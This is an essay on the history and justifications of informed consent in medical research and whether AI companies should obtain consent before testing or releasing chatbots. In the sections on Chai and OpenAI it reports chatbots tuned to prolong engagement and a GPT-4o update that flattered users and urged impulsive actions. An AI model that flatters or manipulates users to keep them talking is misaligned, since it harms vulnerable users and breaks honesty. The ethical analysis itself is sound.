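# Consent in research on people, and whether AI systems may be tested on or released to users without it

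## Where the consent requirement comes from and what it demands

Informed consent is agreement that a competent person gives freely, after learning and understanding what matters to the decision. As a rule, medical researchers must obtain it from research subjects, the people they study, before trying a drug or procedure on them or collecting data about them. An independent ethics committee must also approve the study before it begins. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) also try new systems on people and learn from what happens, usually without seeking comparable consent. Writers on AI ethics disagree about whether these companies should have to seek it. Any answer depends on what the medical rule is. That rule predates the Nuremberg trials, to which people usually trace it, and is less absolute now than it was in 1947.

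### German rules before Nuremberg

Disputes over consent to treatment go back centuries. *Evolution of informed consent in research* describes a 1767 English case in which a patient named Slater sued two practitioners for rebreaking his badly healed leg to try out a straightening device, without telling him or asking him. Consent to research became a public question in Germany in the 1890s. *50 years of the first ethics commission in Germany* reports that Robert Koch had tested tuberculin, his supposed remedy for tuberculosis, on prisoners, and that in 1891, after an outcry, the Prussian interior ministry forbade its use in prisons against the patient's will.

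A year later Albert Neisser, professor of dermatology at Breslau, tested whether blood serum from people with syphilis could protect people without it. He injected the serum into eight female patients who were in hospital for other complaints. Some were minors and some were prostitutes, and he did not obtain their consent. Four later developed syphilis. Moll and Krischel (2023), in *Die Genese des Informed Consent im Kontext der medizinischen Forschungsethik 1900–1931*, quote Neisser as convinced that the women had caught it in the "normal" way, though he conceded in print that the infusions might have done harm. They also quote one of his assistants, who said that the team left alone anyone who expressly refused, and who assumed Neisser knew very well that telling the patients the whole truth would have got them nowhere. The science was also poor, because the trial rested on a mistaken theory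 that a syphilitic foetus could immunise its mother (*Case Neisser*, 2014). Critics at the time passed over the design and attacked the missing consent.

A Munich newspaper printed an anonymous letter about the injections in January 1899, and the Prussian parliament took up the matter. In December 1900 a disciplinary court reprimanded Neisser and fined him 300 marks for injecting minors without asking their parents or guardians, a narrower objection than the public's. The judges accepted the injections of prostitutes as therapy because they might have protected women likely to catch the disease, and the law already let doctors compel prostitutes to undergo treatment.

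That same month the Prussian minister responsible for medicine, Konrad von Studt, sent the heads of hospitals and clinics a directive on interventions that did not serve diagnosis, healing or immunisation. It allowed them only on legally competent adults who had agreed unambiguously after a proper explanation of the possible ill effects. Only the head of the institution, or someone the head had authorised, could carry them out, and the patient's file had to show that these conditions had been met. Moll and Krischel stress that pressure from the press and parliament led to the directive, and that the medical profession had not asked for it.

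Its weak point was the exemption for therapy. Albert Moll, a Berlin neurologist who had collected some 600 published reports of non-therapeutic experiments on people, objected that it was unclear whether "therapeutic" meant useful to the patient being treated or to patients in general. He also doubted that a note in a file proved consent, since many hospital patients had little education and did what doctors told them. Researchers' conduct supported his concerns. Paul Ehrlich had his syphilis drug arsphenamine tried on several hundred patients without first getting their consent, and in 1912 another Berlin researcher had 53 orphans vaccinated against tuberculosis without asking their guardians.

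A fuller set of rules followed a disaster in Lübeck, where a laboratory contaminated a tuberculosis vaccine with live disease germs and 77 people died, most of them children. In February 1931 the Reich interior minister issued guidelines that separated "innovative therapy", meant to help the patient, from "scientific experimentation", meant only to produce knowledge. The English text, *German Guidelines on Human Experimentation*, allows innovative therapy without consent only when a doctor must act urgently to save life or prevent serious damage and could not have asked beforehand. It allows no such exception for scientific experiments. The guidelines also banned experiments on the dying and condemned exploiting patients' poverty to test new treatments. They stayed formally in force until 1945.

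### The Doctors' Trial and the Nuremberg Code

German physicians experimented on thousands of concentration camp prisoners without their consent, and most of the prisoners died or were permanently injured, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Doctors Trial*. In December 1946, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg began trying 23 defendants, 20 of them physicians. The judges convicted 16 and sentenced seven of them to death.

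*Fifty Years Later* (Shuster, 1997) reconstructs how the defence forced the court to say more about research than the prosecution had planned. Defence lawyers argued that the state had ordered the experiments, that the good of the state came before that of the individual, and that the Allies had run similar experiments, including American malaria experiments on prisoners. Werner Leibbrand, a German medical historian and the prosecution's first witness on ethics, then agreed that the American work was wrong too, because prisoners "were in a forced situation and could not be volunteers". The prosecutors now had to explain when a dangerous experiment on a person is permissible. They called Andrew Ivy, an American physiologist, who testified that prisoners in democratic countries can refuse to take part without fear of punishment, and that the malaria experiments on 800 or more of them had therefore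 been justified.

In their judgment of August 1947, the Nuremberg judges set out ten principles now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first begins, "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." *The Nuremberg Code* (1996), a reprint in the *British Medical Journal*, already includes several parts of consent that later rules treat separately. The subject must have legal capacity, be free from force, fraud and constraint, and know and understand enough to decide. Each person who starts, directs or carries out the experiment has a personal duty to ensure this and may not delegate it.

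Consent was never sufficient on its own. Seven of the remaining principles limit what a researcher may do even to a willing subject. For example, the experiment must be expected to give results that no other method would, build on animal studies, avoid unnecessary suffering, and carry no more risk than the importance of the problem justifies. Another principle requires the scientist to be ready to stop. The ninth gives the subject the right to end the experiment, which Shuster identifies as new. Ivy had told the court that this right might not always exist, since the malaria volunteers were already infected. The judges granted it only to a subject who has reached a state in which going on "seems to him to be impossible", whereas subjects today can withdraw without giving a reason.

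Scholars dispute how original the Code was. Ghooi (2011), in *The Nuremberg Code*, compares it with the 1931 guidelines, concludes that six of its ten principles derive from them, and calls this plagiarism. The two documents are similar, but Ghooi offers no other evidence of copying, and there is a documented route by which the wording reached the judges. Shuster traces much of it to two memoranda by Leo Alexander, an American psychiatrist who advised the prosecution, and to principles that Ivy had drafted for the American Medical Association. Ghooi's criticism of Ivy is better supported, because Ivy told the court that no written principles of research existed anywhere before December 1946, when the Prussian directive was already 46 years old.

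Katz (1996), in *The Nuremberg Code and the Nuremberg Trial*, argues from the judgment that the judges meant the Code to apply to ordinary hospital research as well as to Nazi crimes. But MIT Technology Review reports that medical scientists at first considered it poorly conceived and unrealistic, and for decades it had only scattered influence on practice. No country has adopted the whole Code as law. Part of the difficulty was the first principle, which requires subjects to have the legal capacity to consent and makes no provision for anyone else to decide for them. Read literally, it rules out all research on young children and unconscious patients, including research into illnesses that only they have.

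### Beecher, Tuskegee and the Belmont Report

In the United States the Code's lack of effect became plain in 1966, when Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthetist, published "Ethics and Clinical Research" in *The New England Journal of Medicine*. He described 22 studies by respected institutions whose investigators had "risked the health or the life of their subjects" without informed consent. Harvard Magazine's *Brief life of Henry Knowles Beecher, anesthetist and late-blooming ethicist* (2017) reports that in some of these studies researchers infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis and injected live cancer cells into patients who did not know what they were receiving. In another, doctors withheld penicillin from 109 servicemen with streptococcal throat infections, although they knew it usually prevents the rheumatic fever that can follow.

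Beecher had some evidence that his 22 cases were not just the worst that a determined critic could find. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* records that he went through 100 consecutive articles published in 1964 in a single excellent journal and picked out 12 that raised serious ethical concerns. He had first compiled 50 examples for the paper, only two of which mentioned consent. Yet he did not conclude that more consent forms would solve the problem, because he thought a statement that patients had consented was meaningless unless one knew how fully they had been informed. He put more trust in a conscientious and compassionate investigator than in the patient's agreement.

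American officials turned instead to outside review. In 1966 the US Surgeon General called for independent examination of research projects before they began, as *Implementation of Common Rule Changes to the Informed Consent Form* recounts. The policy did not stop a study that the US Public Health Service had been running since 1932 in Macon County, Alabama. Researchers there were observing about 400 poor black men with syphilis to see how the disease develops without treatment. The men did not know that they were research subjects or that they had syphilis. Most believed they were being treated for "bad blood", and the researchers withheld penicillin after it became available in the late 1940s, according to *Historical Perspectives on Ethical and Regulatory Aspects of Human Participants Research*. The Tuskegee study, as it became known, ended only in 1972, the year the journalist Jean Heller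 reported it to the public.

Congress responded with the National Research Act of July 1974, which set up a national commission to identify the principles underlying research on people. The commission's Belmont Report of 1979 is still the usual starting point in American research ethics, and the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) carries the text online as *Read the Belmont Report*. The report distinguishes research from ordinary medical practice, names three principles, and ties each to a practical requirement.

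The first principle, respect for persons, means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those whose ability to do so is reduced. Researchers meet it by obtaining informed consent. Beneficence is the obligation to do no harm, and to maximize likely benefits and minimize likely harms. In practice, it calls for a systematic assessment of risks and benefits. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who enjoys its results, so it governs the choice of subjects. The commissioners' own example was Tuskegee, where researchers used disadvantaged rural black men to study a disease "by no means confined to that population". The Nuremberg Code had no counterpart to this principle. Researchers can obtain informed consent from every subject and still act unjustly if they recruit only people too poor or too dependent to refuse easily.

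### The parts of valid consent

The Belmont Report divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. The Nuremberg judges had already included the capacity to decide and the right to withdraw, which brings the total to five parts. Suppose a hospital wants to compare a new blood thinner with the standard one in patients who have an irregular heartbeat, and a computer will assign each patient to one of the two drugs at random.

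Capacity is the ability to weigh a decision such as whether to take part in a study. A patient with advanced dementia may lack it, and someone entitled to act in his interest must then decide for him. His own wishes still count, and the commissioners wanted researchers to honour the objections of people who cannot consent, unless the study offers a treatment they could not get elsewhere.

Disclosure covers the trial's purpose and procedures, the risks (here, mainly bleeding), the hoped-for benefits, the alternatives, and the subject's freedom to ask questions and to leave. Doctors had traditionally told patients as much as other doctors told theirs, but the commissioners rejected that standard for research because research takes place where no common understanding exists yet. They proposed disclosing what a "reasonable volunteer" would want to know. A volunteer may want to hear more about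 the risks than a patient would, because she does not need to take them for her own care.

A patient can receive every fact and still not understand. She may sign the form believing that her cardiologist has chosen the better drug for her, when the drug will be assigned at random. The researcher must check whether she understands this, for instance by asking her to explain the plan in her own words, and this duty is stronger when the risk is more serious. A hurried or disorganised explanation can undermine consent even when everything in it is true.

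Voluntariness fails in two main ways. Coercion is a deliberate threat of harm, as when a doctor warns the patient that he will stop treating her if she declines. Undue influence is an excessive or improper offer, such as a payment so large that a patient in debt ignores the danger of bleeding. The commissioners admitted that they could not say exactly where acceptable persuasion ends. They also did not settle the old dispute between Leibbrand and Ivy over research on prisoners. They called it a dilemma because barring prisoners from research denies them a choice that other people have, while letting them volunteer exposes them to pressures that free people do not face.

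The last part, the right to withdraw, lets the subject take back consent. If the patient wants to stop after a month, she may do so without giving a reason, and the hospital must go on treating her as before. But withdrawal cannot undo what has already happened. If the trial drug caused a stroke in the second week, being free to leave in the fourth would help her very little, so researchers must settle questions of safety before they recruit anyone.

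### Ethics committees and minimal risk

Present US law combines consent with prior review. Its main instrument is the Common Rule, a regulation that many federal agencies share, which applies mainly to federally funded research. Investigators must give subjects the information described above and must normally document their agreement. Before that, an institutional review board (IRB), the American form of the ethics committee, must approve the study. An IRB has at least five members, including one from outside the sciences and one with no other connection to the institution. The members examine whether the investigators have reduced the risks as far as they can, the expected benefits justify the remaining risks, the selection of subjects is fair, and the consent process is sound. They can require changes or refuse permission.

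A review board exists because the other two safeguards have known weaknesses. Investigators have a stake in their own studies, and Beecher's 22 examples show that even reputable ones ran ethically questionable research when nobody else was checking. Subjects may agree to things they would refuse if they knew as much as a specialist. The board can judge risk with expert knowledge and without the investigator's ambitions, but only the individual patient can say what he or she is willing to bear.

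How strictly a board treats a study depends largely on whether the study involves more than minimal risk. The University of Washington's *Minimal risk* reproduces the federal definition, under which a study is minimal risk if the harm or discomfort researchers expect is no more likely and no greater than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. Drawing a little blood from a healthy adult would normally meet this definition, but randomly assigning people to an untested blood thinner would not.

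The definition does not specify whose daily life is the standard for minimal risk. The commission behind the Belmont Report wanted a single standard based on the general population. HHS officials, writing the preamble to the rule in 1981, referred instead to the daily lives of the research subjects themselves, and the final wording included neither phrase. The National Academies' *Proposed Revisions to the Common Rule for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2014) attributes continuing confusion and wide variation between boards to this omission. If the subjects' own lives are the standard, researchers could expose people who live in a violent neighbourhood or undergo painful procedures every week to more risk while still calling it minimal. That is hard to reconcile with Belmont's principle of justice. The University of Washington has chosen what it calls an absolute standard.

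The minimal-risk label matters because, according to CTSpedia's *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk?"*, an ethics committee may modify or drop the consent requirement for certain kinds of minimal-risk research. This formal permission is called a waiver of consent.

### From "absolutely essential" to a strong default

The medical profession's international code, the Declaration of Helsinki, has developed in a similar way. The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted it in 1964 to protect people from unethical experiments, according to the association's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*. Judges had set the standard for doctors at Nuremberg, but doctors wrote the Declaration themselves and gave more weight to review by other professionals. Shuster reads its successive versions as attempts to supplement consent with peer review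 and, in research combined with treatment, even to make peer review the central principle instead of consent. She reports that some critics accused the association of trying to undermine the Nuremberg Code, but says that every version implicitly accepts the Code's authority.

The current version of the Declaration of Helsinki dates from 2024. A working group from 19 countries prepared it, with two rounds of public comment. It replaces "subjects" with "participants", and the World Medical Association's announcement, *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community*, emphasizes scientific rigour and how researchers distribute benefits, risks and burdens. Consent remains the rule for anyone able to give it. Researchers may still enrol an unconscious patient in some circumstances when no representative is available and the study cannot wait, provided an ethics committee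 has approved the reasons beforehand.

The Belmont Report also allows exceptions to informed consent. It says that respect for persons requires voluntary and informed participation "in most cases", and it accepts that researchers may sometimes withhold part of the truth when full disclosure would ruin the study. The concealment must be truly necessary, it must hide no risk that is more than minimal, and there must be an adequate plan for debriefing, which means telling subjects afterwards what the researchers did and why. The Nuremberg judges had not allowed such concealment, since they required that every subject know the purpose and method of the experiment in advance.

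The consent requirement was strictest in the Nuremberg Code, which practising researchers largely ignored. The earlier German rules had exceptions. The Prussian directive of 1900 exempted everything that counted as therapy, and the 1931 guidelines had an emergency clause. Later codes are worded less strictly than Nuremberg, but they provide for committees that can stop a study, which neither the German rules nor the Nuremberg Code did. Anyone who cites the Nuremberg Code's phrase "absolutely essential" against AI companies is therefore holding them to a stricter consent standard than medical researchers now have to meet.

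The exceptions apply mainly where the risk is small, or where the person cannot decide and someone else has to. Researchers who want to expose a competent adult to a serious risk must still ask first, and they may not go ahead if the adult says no. This rule is close to the one the judges wrote in 1947.

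## The reasons for requiring consent, and which of them apply to AI users

Whether AI companies should have to follow the medical rule on consent depends on the rule's purpose, which philosophers disagree about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* sets out seven justifications, which fall into five groups: respect for autonomy, rights over one's own body and person, protection from harm, protection from misuse by people with power over the subject, and public trust. In medicine the choice between them seldom matters, because under all of them it is wrong to operate on a competent patient who has refused. The choice matters more for chatbots, because the justifications lead to different conclusions about whether users' consent is needed.

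### A chatbot that learns to keep people talking

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research changed its companion chatbots' behaviour for some users to learn which version kept people talking longer. The company runs an app on which chatbots play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Its researchers trained a second model on past conversations to predict whether a given reply would keep the user talking. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, and the user saw only the one that the second model scored highest.

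The researchers measured the effect with A/B tests, in which a company assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares the results. They first tracked conversation length for about twelve hours. If a version beat the previous best, they split new users into two groups of at least 10,000 and counted how many came back over the next thirty days. The method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention, the share of users who return, by more than 30%.

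### Respect for autonomy

Since the 1970s most bioethicists have justified consent by respect for autonomy. The best-known defenders of this view are Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. *Why 'understanding' of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research* quotes Beauchamp and Childress calling respect for autonomy the "primary justification" of consent rules. For them, a person acts autonomously when she acts intentionally, with understanding, and free of influences that control her. The argument is that competent adults have a right to make important decisions about their own lives autonomously, and whether to join a study is one of those decisions. A researcher who enrols someone without asking has taken a decision that belonged to her. Some defenders, such as the philosopher Alan Donagan, base the right to decide on Kant's idea that every person is an end in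 herself, so that it holds even when deciding for herself does her no good.

The chatbot's user chose to open the app, but she did not choose to take part in a comparison, and could not have done so without knowing about it. The second premise, that this was a matter for her to decide, is doubtful. People do not have a right to control everything that affects them. The Stanford entry gives the example of a patient on a transplant list who may fully understand the situation and refuse to wait, but still has no claim to the next organ. Similarly, the chatbot belongs to the company, and users have no general say in how it writes.

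But the company is trying to change when the user stops talking, which is her decision. A version that holds her attention by being funnier gives her a reason to stay, while one that pleads with her not to leave starts to look like the controlling influence that Beauchamp and Childress had in mind. Chai's main training signal was whether the user kept writing, which is the same in both cases.

Autonomy also explains medical practice less well than its popularity suggests. Suppose a patient refuses a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood the facts, and there is no time to correct him. His refusal is uninformed and therefore not autonomous, yet doctors still may not operate on him by force, so there must be another reason to respect his refusal.

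### Rights over one's body and mind

One reason to require consent may be that people have a right over their own bodies. John Locke wrote that "every Man has a Property in his own Person", and modern defenders of self-ownership treat an uninvited medical procedure as a kind of trespass. *Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention* describes the right to bodily integrity as a protection against interference as such, whatever its consequences or motives. On this view, researchers need permission because they intrude on people's bodies, even when the intrusion is harmless or beneficial. The view would also explain a difference that is hard to explain by autonomy: a doctor who examines a patient's testicles for cancer without asking does him a serious wrong, while one who looks hard at a mole on his cheek from across the desk does him little or none.

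Bodily rights do not require the company to get consent for its chatbot test, because nobody touches the user. But they cannot be the only reason for requiring consent, since people also defend it for studies of medical records. *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* argues that patients need consent to guard against stigma and loss of privacy, and to act on their own values.

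People may also have a right over their minds. Douglas (2024), in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, imagines someone who passes a small electric current through a gloomy housemate's brain while the housemate sleeps. The current lifts his mood for a week and has no other effect. Douglas thinks this wrongs the housemate, and argues that a right over one's body cannot explain all of the wrong.

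Douglas's argument applies only partly to chatbots. He is confident that changing a mind by purely physical means interferes with it, but a chatbot changes minds with words that people read and understand. Telling someone truthfully that rain is forecast influences her without interfering with her. Deception, framing and suggestive association fall in what he calls an "expansive grey area". He also points out that complimenting a stranger changes the stranger's mental state without giving him any chance to refuse, yet does him no wrong. Influence alone therefore cannot be enough to require consent, or the company would have to ask users before every update. The means of influence also matter, so a right over one's mind might forbid a chatbot from lying to keep a user online but allow it to tell better stories.

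*Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* notes that Article 3 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees respect for mental as well as physical integrity, but that neither the Charter nor the other treaties that protect mental integrity define it.

### Protection from harm

The simplest justification for requiring consent is that it keeps people safe. Writers usually trace this argument to John Stuart Mill, who held that each person is sovereign "over his own body and mind". Research can hurt people, and investigators may overlook this out of zeal or ambition. Subjects care more about their own good than anyone else does and are usually the best judges of it, so letting each of them refuse should prevent harm.

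Some evidence suggests that ChatGPT could hurt people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, which an ethics committee approved. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and engaging-voice users 6.16. People who spent more time with the chatbot, in any version, ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started.

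The trial gives only qualified support to the worry about engagement. The researchers randomised which version people used but not how long they used it, so they cannot tell whether long conversations made people lonely or people who were becoming lonely talked longer. The engaging voice kept people talking longest, but when the researchers held time constant, its users were less emotionally dependent than text users.

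There are also reports of grave harm. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a *New York Times* investigation found that OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT to increase use. The investigation also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Without a comparison group, this count cannot establish how often ChatGPT causes such crises, but it makes it hard to assume that the risk is trivial.

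The weak premise is that subjects are the best judges of their own interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company first tried on a small number of users, who liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company launched the update because of the users' response. Within days it began to withdraw the update, because the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

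A thumbs-up is not informed consent, and users might have judged differently if they had known about the flattery. But OpenAI could not have warned them, because its launch process did not test for flattery. Consent protects people only from risks that someone can describe to them. The Stanford entry makes a similar point about studies of anonymised health records, where the main danger is a data breach that few patients could assess, and better security protects them more than asking for their consent.

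Users know some things about themselves that the company does not. One may have just lost her husband, and another may find it hard to put the phone down at night. A plain warning about a version built to prolong conversations would be useful to them.

### Being used by someone with a stake in the result

Emanuel, Wendler and Grady (2000), in *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?*, start from a different worry, that clinical research can exploit people because it puts some at risk for the good of others. Even well-meaning investigators may judge badly, because they have a stake in their own studies. Emanuel and colleagues write that enrolling someone without her authorisation treats her "merely as a means" to ends she may not endorse. Someone who gains from a subject's taking part should not be the only judge of whether she does. A related idea, common in political philosophy, is that nobody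 should live under another's arbitrary control. Researchers usually know far more than their subjects, which makes such control easier.

All these premises hold for the chatbot. Irvine and colleagues say companies will often try to maximise retention, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI still treats returning users as a key sign of success. The conflict of interest is arguably worse than in medicine, because the chatbot's maker measures its own gain. A doctor testing a blood thinner may be ambitious, but she measures whether patients have fewer strokes, so she can further her ambition by improving their health.

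Irvine and colleagues suggest that the two interests coincide because people talk longer to a chatbot they enjoy. People probably often do, but the time they spend doesn't show whether they were enjoying themselves or could not stop. Fang and colleagues could study the difference only because they asked people separately about dependence.

One objection is that every business uses its customers for its own ends. A supermarket can move the bread to the back of the shop to see whether people buy more on the way, and it isn't expected to get their consent. The Stanford entry notes that in most commercial transactions the law does not require sellers to disclose everything relevant or to check that buyers have understood it. Customers are not *merely* means, because they want the exchange too. This argument works well for small changes to a product, but it weakens as the company pursues results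 that users would reject if they knew about them, since those results were not part of the exchange they agreed to.

### Public trust

The last justification concerns public trust in medicine rather than the individual subject. Medicine depends on people who follow advice, donate organs and volunteer for trials. They will stop if they learn that doctors experiment on patients in secret, so doctors should ask for consent. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill and others have argued that consent can help restore trust. *Introducing dynamic consent for improved trust and privacy in research* interprets the main research codes as attempts to restore trust after scandals such as Tuskegee.

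The argument from trust is harder to apply to AI users. Almost everyone has a stake in the survival of medical research, but it is less clear that the public has a stake in companies learning how to lengthen conversations. If users stopped trusting the companies, the loss might be mainly the companies' own. However, the distrust may spread to AI systems that people do need, such as those that help doctors read scans.

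A second difficulty is that an argument from trust seems to make an act wrong only if people are likely to find out. Critics point out that, by this reasoning, secretly drugging a patient would be more acceptable if the drug left no trace. A/B tests also leave almost no trace, because each user sees only one version and has nothing to compare it with.

Some writers avoid this by arguing that a doctor must ask because the patient has already trusted her, whether or not anyone ever learns what she did. This argument applies well to companion chatbots, because a company that presents its product as a friend or mentor has invited trust. OpenAI acknowledged after the failed update that people had come to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice".

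### Is consent fundamental?

Some critics think bioethicists have given consent too large a role. Emanuel and colleagues call it neither necessary nor sufficient for ethical research, and place it sixth in a list of seven requirements. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel has since listed sixteen conditions for experiments with new technology.

| Requirement | What it asks of a study | The engagement chatbot |
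|---|---|---|
| Social or scientific value | It could improve health or produce knowledge that others will see | Weak if the company learns only how to hold attention; stronger if it publishes |
| Scientific validity | Sound methods and enough subjects | Easy to meet with thousands of randomly assigned users |
| Fair subject selection | Scientific aims, not vulnerability or privilege, decide who takes part | Random assignment helps, though a companion app may attract lonely people |
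| Favourable risk-benefit ratio | Risks are as low as possible and in proportion to the benefits | Unknown unless the company measures well-being as well as minutes |
| Independent review | Unaffiliated people can approve, change or stop the study | The product team cannot do this for itself |
| Informed consent | Subjects understand the study and join voluntarily | Feasible, because the company can ask inside the app |
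| Respect for potential and enrolled subjects | Privacy, freedom to withdraw, news of fresh risks, monitoring, and a report of the results | A user can close the app but cannot knowingly leave a test she has not heard of |

The claim that consent is never sufficient has wide support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* reports that most theorists reject the view that people's agreement always makes it acceptable to risk their safety for others' benefit. A user's consent, given by ticking a box, would not justify a chatbot test that had no value and a real chance of harm.

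Emanuel and colleagues write that consent is not necessary, but also that a study must satisfy all seven of their requirements, which include consent. They reconcile the two claims by treating independent review and consent as procedures, while the other five requirements express values that no study may neglect. Another procedure can sometimes replace asking for consent. Their examples are an instruction that a patient wrote in advance, and the kind of emergency research on unconscious patients that the Declaration of Helsinki also permits. In both cases the researchers cannot ask the subject, but the chatbot company can ask its users, so these exceptions give it little help.

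Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, argue that people already have obligations to one another, such as not to assault, deceive or coerce, and that consent waives one of these obligations for a particular purpose and within limits. A patient who agrees to have her appendix out lifts the surgeon's duty not to cut her, for that operation only. Their chapter *How to rethink informed consent* also criticises picturing information as something that flows from one person to another, because this hides the act of communicating. Terms of service are a good example, since a company can deliver forty pages of text to a user and communicate nothing.

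On their account, we should ask what the company would be doing wrong if the user had not consented to the chatbot test, instead of whether she consented. If the company only varies the number of jokes the chatbot tells, it may be doing nothing wrong, and then she has no claim to waive. If the chatbot tells her that it will be lonely when she logs off, the company is deceiving her. She could waive her claim not to be deceived, as people do at a magic show, but only if she knew what she was waiving. A general clause about "improving our services" is too vague for her to know that.

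People who think autonomy is the basic reason for requiring consent have several replies. Beauchamp and Childress consider a doctor who explains a risk well but then notices that the patient has misunderstood it. Most people think the doctor should explain it again. Nobody has deceived or coerced the patient, so if consent existed only to prevent abuse, the doctor would already have done enough. Her duty to try again makes sense if the purpose of consent is for the patient to make an informed decision.

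In *Is respect for autonomy defensible?*, Wilson (2007) accepts O'Neill's point that autonomous choices do not deserve respect simply because they are autonomous. But he argues that her alternative principle cannot explain why coercion is wrong. He prefers to base consent on respect for persons as ends and on letting people make certain kinds of decision themselves.

The waiver account also has to explain why only the patient can lift the surgeon's duty not to cut her. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* gives the most likely answer. It accepts that consent works as a waiver, and holds that people have the rights they waive because they are authors of their own lives. If that is right, autonomy still explains why consent matters, even though Manson and O'Neill have correctly described how it works.

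### What each justification predicts for AI

If consent is required to protect people's autonomy, companies should ask for it whenever they try to change what users decide, even when the test is harmless. They need not ask before moving to faster servers. An opt-in trial would meet this requirement, and OpenAI planned to add one, which it called an "alpha" phase, after the GPT-4o update failed.

Bodily rights place no duties on a company that only exchanges text with people, but they place extensive duties on one whose AI controls a brain implant or an insulin pump. A right over one's mind, if there is one, would rule out certain methods of persuasion but would not restrict other tests.

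If the purpose of requiring consent is to protect people, greater risks call for stronger protection, though often not in the form of consent. When neither users nor the company can foresee the harm, careful monitoring and a quick way to withdraw the system will protect people better than a consent form. When the company knows of a danger and users can judge whether it applies to them, the company should tell them and let them choose.

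Conflicts of interest are a reason to require a check that the company does not control, such as consent or independent review. A company that profits from the result needs both more than a university running the same test does. Keeping people's trust mainly requires openness. *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent* reports that many people want to know they are in a study even when researchers are allowed to proceed without their consent, and a company could tell them with a notice on the screen.

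These demands assume that the company can deal with users one at a time. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that requiring each person's consent is unworkable when a risk falls on a whole group, because any member could then block the decision for everyone. The reasons for requiring consent also differ in whether they depend on the company trying to learn something. A harmful chatbot is just as harmful when nobody is collecting data, so the need to protect users applies equally to a test and to an ordinary product. The complaint that users are treated as a means to someone else's knowledge applies only to experiments.

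## Deciding whether a release is an experiment on people

Suppose a company has built a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms and medicines. At first only its own engineers use it, in the laboratory. Next the company runs an A/B test on 20,000 users of its existing health app, in which a random half get the new chatbot and the rest keep the old one. It then begins a staged release, giving the chatbot to 1% of all users and widening access every week unless it sees serious trouble. Finally it launches the chatbot to everyone. The company learns something at each step. Whether it is also experimenting on people depends on what counts as an experiment, and definitions range from a fairly narrow regulatory phrase to a view that counts most important inventions as experiments on the public.

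### Research and practice

The Belmont Report distinguishes research from medical practice to establish which activities need review, because doctors try things on patients every day. It defines "practice" as an intervention whose sole purpose is to help the individual patient and that has a reasonable chance of success. "Research" is an activity meant to test a hypothesis and draw conclusions that contribute to "generalizable knowledge". The Common Rule uses the same phrase, defining research as a systematic investigation that aims to produce or contribute to such knowledge.

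Under this definition, whether an activity is research depends on its purpose, not its novelty. A surgeon who improvises an untried technique to save a patient is practising medicine. But the commissioners added that doctors should soon study radically new procedures in formal research, and that an activity with any element of research should go to review.

The engineers in the laboratory may well produce generalizable knowledge about software, but they have no research subjects unless they bring people in and study their reactions. The A/B test is harder to classify. A company that only wants to know whether its own customers do better with the new chatbot can say it is improving a product, but the same test becomes research if the company wants to find out how patients in general respond to medical chatbots. Chai Research published its engagement tests as a method that other chatbot makers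 could use, so its users look like research subjects. A rival that ran identical tests and kept the results to itself could more easily deny that its users were research subjects. This is awkward, because publishing benefits the public and adds nothing to the users' risk.

The staged release and the full launch normally fall outside the definition of research, since the company is learning about one product in order to sell it. They are not practice either, because no company launches a chatbot solely for the good of each person who uses it. The commissioners had in mind a professional who already has a duty to her patient, and that duty protects the patient when no committee reviews her work. Users of a new product may have neither a committee nor such a duty to protect them.

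### Intervening and measuring

Social scientists usually define an experiment by what the investigator does, regardless of how she plans to use the results. In *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, Mollen (2024) gives the example of researchers who use location data to measure a crowd's density. They are only observing, but if they change the wording on a digital billboard to see whether the crowd grows, they are experimenting, because they bring about the thing they study. He thinks this gives them extra responsibility for what happens.

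Some methodologists define experiments more strictly. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* (Kroes, 2015) quotes one who names random assignment, manipulation and controlled measurement as the features that make experiments unique. Random assignment matters because the groups being compared then differ, apart from chance, only in what the investigator did to them. If one group fares worse, the investigator has good reason to think the intervention caused it.

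The health company's A/B test has all these features, so it is an experiment on 20,000 people whether or not anyone publishes the results. It is less clear whether the staged release is an experiment. The company intervenes and monitors, but if the first 1% of users are volunteers, they may differ from the rest. If they report more anxiety about their health, the company cannot tell whether the chatbot made them anxious or anxious people were more likely to volunteer. If the company instead picks the 1% at random and compares them with everyone else, the staged release is a large A/B test.

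After a company launches a chatbot to everyone, it has no group of non-users left for comparison. It can still compare users before and after the launch, though other things will have changed in the meantime. If it launches the chatbot and monitors nothing, it is not experimenting under this definition, however little it knows about the dangers.

### Technology as a social experiment

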